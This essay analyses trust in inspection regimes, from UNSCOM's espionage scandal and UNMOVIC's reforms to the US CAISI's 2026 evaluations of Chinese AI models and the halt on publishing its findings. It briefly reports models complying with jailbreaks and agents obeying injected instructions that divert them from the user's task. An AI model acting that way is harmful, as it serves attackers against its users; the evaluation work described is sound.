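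UNSCOM had asked for that operation, but it apparently knew nothing of another. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes it, citing a *Washington Post* report of March 1999. In 1996 American technicians installed a system to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. They hid antennas in it that picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. These messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task. It was hard for UNSCOM to notice the antennas because the technicians who had hidden them also maintained the equipment.

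### The December 1998 report

Iraq stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its routine monitoring in October. On 14 November, with American and British air strikes imminent, Iraq promised full cooperation. The UN Security Council left it to UNSCOM and the IAEA to judge whether Iraq kept the promise.

The IAEA and Butler reported on 15 December and disagreed about Iraq's cooperation. The IAEA said it had received enough cooperation to do its work. Butler said Iraq had withheld documents and obstructed or blocked some inspections. The best-known case was at the headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath party. Iraq's oil minister did not deny that inspectors had been kept out, but said they had broken an agreement on sensitive sites.

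Both reports may have been accurate. The IAEA had finished most of its destruction work by the end of 1992, while UNSCOM was still looking for things much easier to hide. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA until 1997, later gave another reason its inspections had seemed less confrontational. He told International Information Programs, a US government news service, that the difference was one of "style", and pointed out that the IAEA's inspectors were long-term international staff.

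Washington and London ordered the attack on 13 December without waiting for either report, because they expected a negative one, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*. The strikes began on 16 December, while the Council was meeting to discuss the reports, and continued for 70 hours against more than 100 targets. Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment* (1999) lists the positions of 14 Council members that night. Nine opposed the strikes, and only Japan, Portugal and Slovenia supported the United States and Britain.

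China's ambassador accused Butler, UNSCOM's leader, of playing "a dishonourable role". Butler replied that the report rested on the work of UNSCOM's experts and "danced to no one's tune". Nothing in these accounts disproves his claim. But the attack had been ordered before the report existed, so his findings looked like a pretext even to governments that accepted the facts in them.

### January 1999

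Less than three weeks after the December strikes, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's guards. Lynch's *Globe* article, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (1999), reported that the operation was meant to track Hussein's movements. The reports also suggested that the recordings had helped to choose targets for the strikes. A day later, American officials told *The New York Times* that spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Solomon quotes the *Times* passage in *War and Forgetfulness*.

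The Clinton administration admitted the eavesdropping that UNSCOM had requested. It argued that the Council had called on states to help the inspectors, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same units to guard its weapons and its president. Officials conceded to TIME that the recordings contained details of possible bombing targets, but said they had been only moderately useful. The White House would not comment directly on the hidden antennas. Its spokesman, David Leavy, said in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had served to undermine the Iraqi regime. This careful answer did not cover the antennas, which had not been gathering intelligence for UNSCOM. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Butler, and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, all denied knowing about the antennas.

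Butler soon suspended the U-2 flights, which had given him some of his best evidence, to protect what was left of UNSCOM's reputation. He wanted "no opportunity for a misinterpretation of events", according to Stewart (1999), in *Butler Admits Weapons Outfit Faces Overhaul*. In February he announced that he would not seek another term. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that some officials worried the affair would damage other UN disarmament work.

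It is hard to say how much damage the spying did. Iraq had ended cooperation months before newspapers reported the spying, and its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said the missiles had "killed UNSCOM". Russia, France and China already wanted the sanctions lifted. Russia had also sent a senior KGB officer to serve with the inspectors, and Butler accused it of "crocodile tears". Still, the revelations gave these governments a reason to get rid of UNSCOM that was unrelated to whether Iraq still had weapons. UN inspectors did not return until November 2002.

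### UNMOVIC and the one-way rule

In December 1999 the Council voted to replace UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC); four of the Council's fifteen members abstained. During the debate one representative complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authority (United Nations, 1999). Blix became UNMOVIC's chairman. The plan for UNMOVIC that the United Nations (2000) published the following April seems designed to correct UNSCOM's faults.

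| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Inspectors mostly on loan from governments, which paid them | UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government |
| Money | Frozen Iraqi assets and donations, then Iraqi oil revenue from late 1996 | Iraqi oil revenue from the start |
| Equipment | Usually came with crews from the country that lent it | UNMOVIC responsible for installation and maintenance |
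| Intelligence | Governments supplied it, and the United States also collected it | Governments may supply it but get none back |
| Advisory commissioners | Met about twice a year | Meet at least every three months |

The change in funding mattered least. UNSCOM had received a steady income from oil revenue for over a year when American agents installed the automatic devices in Baghdad, but it still relied on borrowed people and equipment.

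Under the one-way intelligence rule, which Amorim's panel proposed in 1999, governments may give inspectors information but inspectors may not give any in return. UNMOVIC's plan required all intelligence to go through the chairman or a single office, which judged its usefulness and passed it only to people the chairman named. Blix wanted several sources for any claim because, he said, governments also supply disinformation.

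The rule would have forbidden the March 1998 arrangement, under which an American agency received recordings obtained through UNSCOM's access. It could not by itself have stopped the hidden antennas, because a rule about sharing doesn't prevent people from collecting information secretly. UNMOVIC's control over its own staff and equipment was better protection against that. Such control would matter just as much in classified AI testing, where an intelligence agency may supply both the secret material and the people allowed to see it.

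Even the one-way rule let some information reach intelligence agencies, because the plan allowed inspectors to ask governments for clarification and tell them what would be of interest. An agency can learn a good deal from the questions it gets. The rule also gave agencies less reason to contribute, since they got nothing back.

### UNMOVIC's reports and the 2003 war

Despite UNMOVIC's better rules, Iraq refused to admit it for nearly three years, as Blix recalled in a statement reprinted by The Wednesday Report, and gave way only after appeals from Arab states and pressure from the United States and others. UNMOVIC was also weaker than UNSCOM at first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections 1991-1998*, it could not enter sites that Iraq called presidential until the UN Security Council gave it new powers in November 2002.

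On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Council that his inspectors had made about 300 visits to more than 230 sites. He said Iraq had let them into every site they wanted to inspect, nearly always promptly, but did not seem to have genuinely accepted that it must disarm. CNN (2003) reported that minutes before Blix spoke, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, had announced that Iraq was not cooperating as required.

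Blix's later reports were less useful to anyone arguing for war. In February he said the inspectors had found no banned weapons apart from a few empty chemical munitions. He warned the Council not to assume that weapons existed just because Iraq could not account for them. In March he reported that Iraq was destroying missiles over the permitted range, and estimated that the remaining work would take months. By then, UNMOVIC had sorted about 100 unresolved questions into 29 groups.

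France, Germany and Russia asked the Security Council to meet on 19 March to discuss the remaining disarmament tasks, according to MEED's *Blix lists disarmament tasks as US moves towards war*. Blix presented his work programme that day. A month later, in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) recounted that his inspectors had left Iraq on 18 March and that the war began as the Council was considering the programme. The governments that invaded had decided that they could not wait for UNMOVIC, and they did not have to show that it was biased or its inspections poor. Other governments' trust in an inspection procedure cannot stop a government that is ready to act alone.

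After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country under Duelfer, Butler's former deputy. In 2004 it reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. It found no stockpiles of biological weapons, though it believed that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild some of his arsenal once sanctions ended. The American government had gone to war over these weapons and had strong reason to want them found, so the group's failure to find them was very persuasive.

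These results support much of what UNSCOM had reported, including its claim to have eliminated most of the arsenal, even though several Council members had stopped trusting it by 1999. UNSCOM was also honest in listing items as missing, because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret and kept too few records to prove it. UNSCOM's chairman, Butler, went beyond those lists in July 1999 when he said he felt "certain" that Iraq had resumed making chemical and biological agents, but the Survey Group found no sign that it had.

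## The US centre's tests of Chinese models

The US centre can download most leading Chinese AI models and run them on its own computers, so it doesn't need China's permission to test them, as UN inspectors needed Iraq's to enter a warehouse. It published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. Because most of these models are open-weight, other laboratories can repeat many of the tests, which should make the results easier to trust than most government findings about a rival. However, the centre had orders to promote American technology as well as measure it.

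### The 2025 mandate

The Commerce Department issued those orders in June 2025, when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. It told the centre to oppose foreign regulation of American companies and help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". The centre was also to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems", track the adoption of foreign ones, and look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. A month later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan added the task of publishing, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's "talking points and censorship". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes this instruction in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

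Politicians told the centre to test Chinese models because they were Chinese. The politicians also had a good technical reason, since American companies were already building products on these models. The testers ran the same tests on American models, but in these five evaluations they did so only for comparison.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

In the first evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), 13 of which measured performance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the centre is part of, summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark.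 The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

DeepSeek did worst on security. Its most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. According to iHLS, the centre also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics to see how often they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

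In December 2025 the centre published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on eight capability benchmarks. The centre rated it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of one set of cyber tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. It came first on a set of competition maths problems, with 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Party's talking points, much like those of DeepSeek R1-0528, but its answers in English matched only 7%.

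The centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering five fields. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning their questions were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. CAISI (2026) put V4 "about 8 months" behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4 matched American models only two months old. The centre also found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

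In July the centre published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release in June, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack the centre tried and refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused exploit-development tasks that weren't framed as overtly malicious, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

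The US centre conducted its fifth evaluation jointly with the UK institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable models had completed it six or seven times.

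The institutes attached several caveats to these results. The simulated network had no active defenders and had a path deliberately left open for the attacker. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so members of the public would meet more resistance from those models. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

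### How scores become months

To get from test scores to a lag in months, the centre first combines all of a model's results into one number. It uses item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for human exams. A plain average is misleading if candidates sit different papers, because some papers are harder. IRT avoids this by estimating the difficulty of every question along with the ability of every candidate. In the centre's version, the probability that model i solves task j is

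p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. For the V4 evaluation, the table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

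The centre then rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

The next step is to work out when American models had the same ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to do this. Suppose American companies released a model scoring 700 in January and one scoring 900 in May, and a Chinese model scores 800 in September. The lag is eight months if measured from the nearest American score below the Chinese model's, and four months if measured from the nearest one above. The third method draws a straight line between the two American scores, which passes 800 in March and gives a lag of six months.

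The centre draws a trend line through each country's frontier models, counting only those that beat every earlier model from the same country. It also names an American model similar in ability to the Chinese model being tested. By both methods, V4 was about eight months behind the American models.

Gaps measured in points and in months need not agree. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. But it also estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The same gap in ability can therefore be reported as quite different lengths of time.

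IRT has statistical weaknesses too. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated test results under 18,000 sets of conditions. They found that some common ways of fitting an IRT model can produce unreliable rankings when there are few AI models or their abilities cluster together. The centre's 35 models are few by the standards of human exams.

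*Position* (2025) also objects that two equally accurate models can receive different ability scores if they miss different questions. This applies to versions of IRT that give more weight to questions that better separate strong candidates from weak ones. But the centre uses the simplest version, which assumes that all questions separate them equally well. Using this version also requires a second strong assumption, that a single number can describe how good a model is at everything.

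### How the choice of benchmarks changes the lag

V4's results cast doubt on that assumption. The model trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on three benchmarks and by no more than 7 on the other six.

| Benchmark | Field | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 32% | 46% | 71% | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% | 20% |
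| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% | 10% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 97% | 92% | 100% | 6.7% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96% | 95% | 96% | 6.7% |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 96% | 94% | 99% | 6.7% |

The centre gives each field equal weight and divides that weight equally among the field's benchmarks. Cyber security and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so V4's three worst results carried half the total weight. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but scored 199 points lower overall.

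An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that American models gain 50 points a month on every kind of test, and that a Chinese model trails them by 100 points on public tests and 500 on private ones. A real IRT fit would not average the gaps this neatly, but the lag would change in roughly this way:

| Weight on private tests | Average gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 200 points | 4 months |
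| Half | 300 points | 6 months |
| Three quarters | 400 points | 8 months |

Every row shows the same Chinese model, and every score is accurate. An institute could therefore report a longer or shorter lag just by choosing different benchmarks.

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attributed the size of V4's deficit to the same three benchmarks. They pointed out that the centre had run only part of the cyber benchmark on V4 and estimated the rest, that outsiders cannot see PortBench, and that the centre scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They also thought the centre's test software was too simple, because programmers use these models with much more elaborate tools. But simple software may lower American models' scores as well. Brand and Lambert disagree with each other about whether the true gap is smaller or larger.

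The centre has good reason to rely on private tests, because developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, and their scores then overstate what their models can do. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones. On that evidence, a careful tester should expect a gap close to the centre's figure of eight months. However, outsiders, including foreign governments, cannot repeat private tests to check the results.

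The centre also committed itself to its set of benchmarks before it saw V4's results. It therefore couldn't have chosen tests to fit those results, but it could still have chosen them with a good idea of where Chinese models are weak. Two months later, for GLM-5.2, the centre dropped ARC-AGI-2, which had made up a fifth of the weighting in V4's evaluation, and added a second cyber benchmark. It rated GLM-5.2 about six months behind, compared with eight for V4. GLM-5.2 may well be the better model, but a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the change of tests.

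Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, nevertheless singles out the centre's recent work as a good example of how to combine different measurements. The centre gives every model the same basic software and computing allowance, includes held-out tasks, and reports the cost alongside the score. It also publishes its formula and many of its settings. It repeated some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own tests to check that it had set up their models properly. For the maths benchmarks it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. These steps suggest that the centre was not trying to make the models look bad.

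### Prices, talking points and headlines

The choice of comparison model matters most for cost. In 2025 the centre compared V3.1 with GPT-5-mini, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance, so NIST's summary listed cost among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. In 2026 the centre excluded American models that were significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), leaving only GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison.

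That rule makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model, but it also ensures that V4 is compared with a cheap one. The UK institute instead compared V4 with Opus 4.5, a model of similar ability on its cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved reliably, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Depending on the comparison, a minister could truthfully call V4 slightly or enormously cheaper than its American rivals.

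The test for Communist Party narratives reflects politics most directly, because the White House ordered it. It measures something real that a company building a search engine or a history course would want to know. But it counts agreement with only one government's false claims, so an American model that repeated misleading American narratives would lose no points.

The published results also don't support every claim based on them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official, says the centre has found that ideological alignment deepens with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Chinese. The December 2025 results hardly fit this claim, since Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model and was "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic.

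The centre's later reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 dropped the narrative test. If the government had simply wanted as much material against China as possible, it would presumably have kept publishing these results. In August 2026, Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Khanna also asked about reports that officials had blocked the centre from publishing assessments.

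An earlier delay suggests that officials already had some control over what the centre published. The former State Department official recalls that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. If this one person's account is accurate, political indecision kept the testers from informing the public when interest in R1 was highest.

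Most of the exaggeration came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the 2025 evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This fairly summarised the cyber results, but not the knowledge tests. In the scores the centre published in December, DeepSeek's V3.1 was less than a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks. Tom's Hardware noted that the testers had not included DeepSeek's new V3.2, although this may be only because it was so new.

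The evaluation pleased people who already distrusted Chinese AI. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one reaction that it "confirms what people have long warned". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, used the full report's own data to argue that it contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data, and that NIST had turned open science into a security scare.

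Most of the criticism has been about the choice of tests and the interpretation of the results rather than the accuracy of the scores. This is to be expected, since other people can run the same models and check the scores. The disputes over Soviet bomb yields in the 1980s followed a similar pattern.

Findings that favour Chinese models, such as V4's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, should be the most persuasive, since political pressure is unlikely to have produced them. Praise for a Chinese model's abilities is harder to interpret because it can suit some American officials. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks used K3's strong results on a public coding leaderboard to argue that the United States should regulate AI lightly or lose the race. Six days later, the centre and its British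 partner reported that K3 was well behind in cyber security. Lutnick wanted Chinese models to look weak, but Sacks could use strong results to support his argument, so it is unclear which result a politically loyal tester would have favoured.

### Why the British figure is lower

The UK institute estimates a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which is shorter than the centre's eight months, but the two figures measure different things. The UK figure covers only cyber security, while the centre's figure for V4 combines five fields, including abstract reasoning, where V4 did badly. The UK institute also compared open models with closed ones, whereas the centre compared Chinese models with American ones. This difference mattered little in practice, because both open models in the UK test were Chinese and the closed models it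 matched them with were American.

The British range also combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the long simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4 fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 and had not been at the cyber frontier when it was released. The upper end of the range therefore describes GLM-5.2, and V4 was further behind on that test. The UK institute treated the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of this kind.

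The US centre and the UK institute both measured GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, and both judged them similar to those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Each institute used its own selection of tasks and published its result separately. The results are not fully independent, because the two institutes work closely together and the centre runs its agent tests on software that the UK institute developed. Still, the UK institute had no orders to establish American dominance, and its result gives no sign that the centre understated GLM-5.2's abilities.

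Other estimates fall on both sides of these. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% (reported in Caixin Global, 2026). The percentage gap can be small even when the lag is several months, especially on tests where all the leading models score above 90%. The British estimate is the most useful for someone preparing defences against cyber attacks, because it indicates how long they have before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

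### Test results as grounds for restrictions

The *Just Security* article proposes that the government use the centre's results to restrict Chinese models. The centre would first test these models regularly and publish the results, preferably together with allied institutes. The article estimates that a robust operation would cost $60 million a year. NIST would then write standards for a trustworthy model, covering its resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, any backdoors, and its ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. The standards would apply to both American and foreign models and would at first be voluntary. Cloud companies and large buyers would adopt them first, and federal purchasing rules would follow.

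Finally, the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China. The article cites two precedents. In 2024 the department banned products from the Russian security company Kaspersky, regardless of how well they worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the country's intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of Chinese technology for connected cars. If the department followed the second precedent, test results would help it decide which models and uses to restrict.

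The case for testing models before banning them is fairly strong. A ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, and it could not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Joint assessments with allies would also make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as protectionism. The Kimi K3 assessment showed that two governments could publish joint results within a week of a model's release.

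The danger is that everyone would know what the tests were for. The standards do not exist yet, but the author already expects no Chinese model to come close to passing them, and also wants the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers through tighter export controls. In these circumstances, an institute can bring about a ban through its choice of pass mark, without altering any scores. The standard on ideological alignment is particularly awkward because it would test for loyalty to a foreign adversary, and an American model could hardly fail it. A foreign government would have good reason to ask whether any Chinese model could pass.

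Some Chinese commentators already see American testing proposals as political. In September 2026, Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business and technology site, published a translation of an American think-tank report urging the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major model release. The site's editors wrote that the report did not represent objective facts and that it ultimately used talk of security threats to lobby the American state to suppress China. They were responding to a policy proposal, so this is not evidence that Chinese experts reject the centre's scores. But if the centre's reports start to trigger bans, such commentators will have less reason to distinguish its scores from proposals like this one.

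American politicians may not accept a favourable result either. In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that low cost and near-frontier performance were driving the adoption of Chinese models in the United States. It also warned that the models' behaviour and security can differ from those of other models "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is technically plausible, because testing cannot prove that a model has no hidden backdoor. But if politicians use a bad result to justify a restriction and dismiss a good one because the tests may have missed something, Chinese developers have little to gain from making their models safer.

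## The US centre's 2026 halt on publishing its findings

In June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing reports on the AI models it tests. The centre published two more in July, both on Chinese models. The last report devoted to an American model on NIST's list of the centre's publications dates from late 2024, although the centre regularly tests American models.

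### A deleted announcement and a new order

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, and dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and many people assumed that this dispute was why Burns lost the job.

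On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre access to their models before deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported the centre had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's orders and the AI Action Plan. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reported that the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

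Rozen (2026) discovered that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 11 May (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The department gave no reason. In August, CNN's Gold reported that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an order the president was about to sign (*‘It feels like early COVID’*). The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

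President Trump signed the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but the order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST. The order does not mention the centre or forbid it to publish.

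A week later *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported the instruction to stop. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. The centre would continue testing models internally. When asked, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda.

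### What the centre published

The 60 days ended at the beginning of August, but an Associated Press story on ABC News on 8 November still described the centre, too broadly, as having "stopped publishing its research". The table lists the centre's model reports since late 2024 and its other publications since May 2026. NIST's list does not date the last three items, so their dates are inferred from their contents.

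| Date | Publication | Models assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Joint pre-deployment test with the UK institute | American |
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of three DeepSeek models | Chinese |
| December 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | Chinese |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese |
| 5 May 2026 | Testing agreements with three developers (deleted within a week) | None |
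| **9 June 2026** | ***The Wall Street Journal* reports the instruction to stop** | |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese |
| 23 July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Chinese |
| After 14 August 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese |
| Autumn 2026 | Practices for handling incidents during training and testing | None |
| Autumn 2026 | Draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harm | None |

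The instruction does not seem to have slowed the reports on Chinese models much. The centre finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Either the instruction never covered Chinese models or somebody allowed exceptions for them.

The centre was already publishing selectively before the instruction. By early May it had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a handful, and all the model reports it had published since the change of administration were about Chinese models. The instruction mainly ruled out reports on American models, which the centre had not been publishing.

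In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the government's action had no basis in technical facts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre seems to have tested Mythos days before Anthropic took it offline. The centre's results might have settled the dispute, but outsiders have not seen them.

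Officials had held back results on a Chinese model before. The centre reportedly tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. It did not publish results until 30 September, when NIST released an evaluation of R1 and two newer DeepSeek models. The findings were bad for DeepSeek, so a government that wanted to discredit Chinese AI had good reason to publish them sooner. The delay fits the former State Department official's account of indecision at the Commerce Department better than it fits a plan.

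### The objections of Budd and Khanna

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also accepted much of the case for secrecy, praising the NSA's expertise and warning that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. Budd understood the order to let the NSA's director decide when the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers, but the order's wording is ambiguous and may let the director decide only which models are covered.

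Seven weeks later Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. His letter asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted announcement and the reported block on publishing, and to reply by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Fall had already resigned after about three months. The department confirmed the resignation on 20 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as the centre's acting director, and in November it still had no permanent director.

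Both letters covered the halt in general, but their examples of useful reports were about Chinese models. Budd valued the warnings about DeepSeek's security, and Khanna wanted the centre to resume publishing results on Chinese propaganda. Neither asked specifically for a report on an American model. Officials could satisfy Congress with little effort by publishing more about China, which would make the imbalance worse.

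### What foreign governments can infer from silence

Readers can infer a bad result from the centre's silence only if they know that a result exists and believe that the centre would have published a good one. They know that results exist because the centre announced its 40 evaluations before the page vanished. But under a rule against publishing anything about American models, the centre would withhold good results too, so its silence about those models doesn't imply bad ones.

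Suppose a foreign government thinks that half the centre's tests of American models produce alarming results. If the centre hides every result, its silence about a model leaves the probability of an alarming result at 50%. If it releases reassuring results and hides alarming ones, silence means the result was alarming. If the government thinks the first policy is 70% likely and the second 30%, it should raise its estimate for one unreported model from 50% to 59%. After ten unreported models in a row, the second policy is very hard to believe, because all ten results would have had to be alarming, so the estimate for each model drops back to almost exactly 50%.

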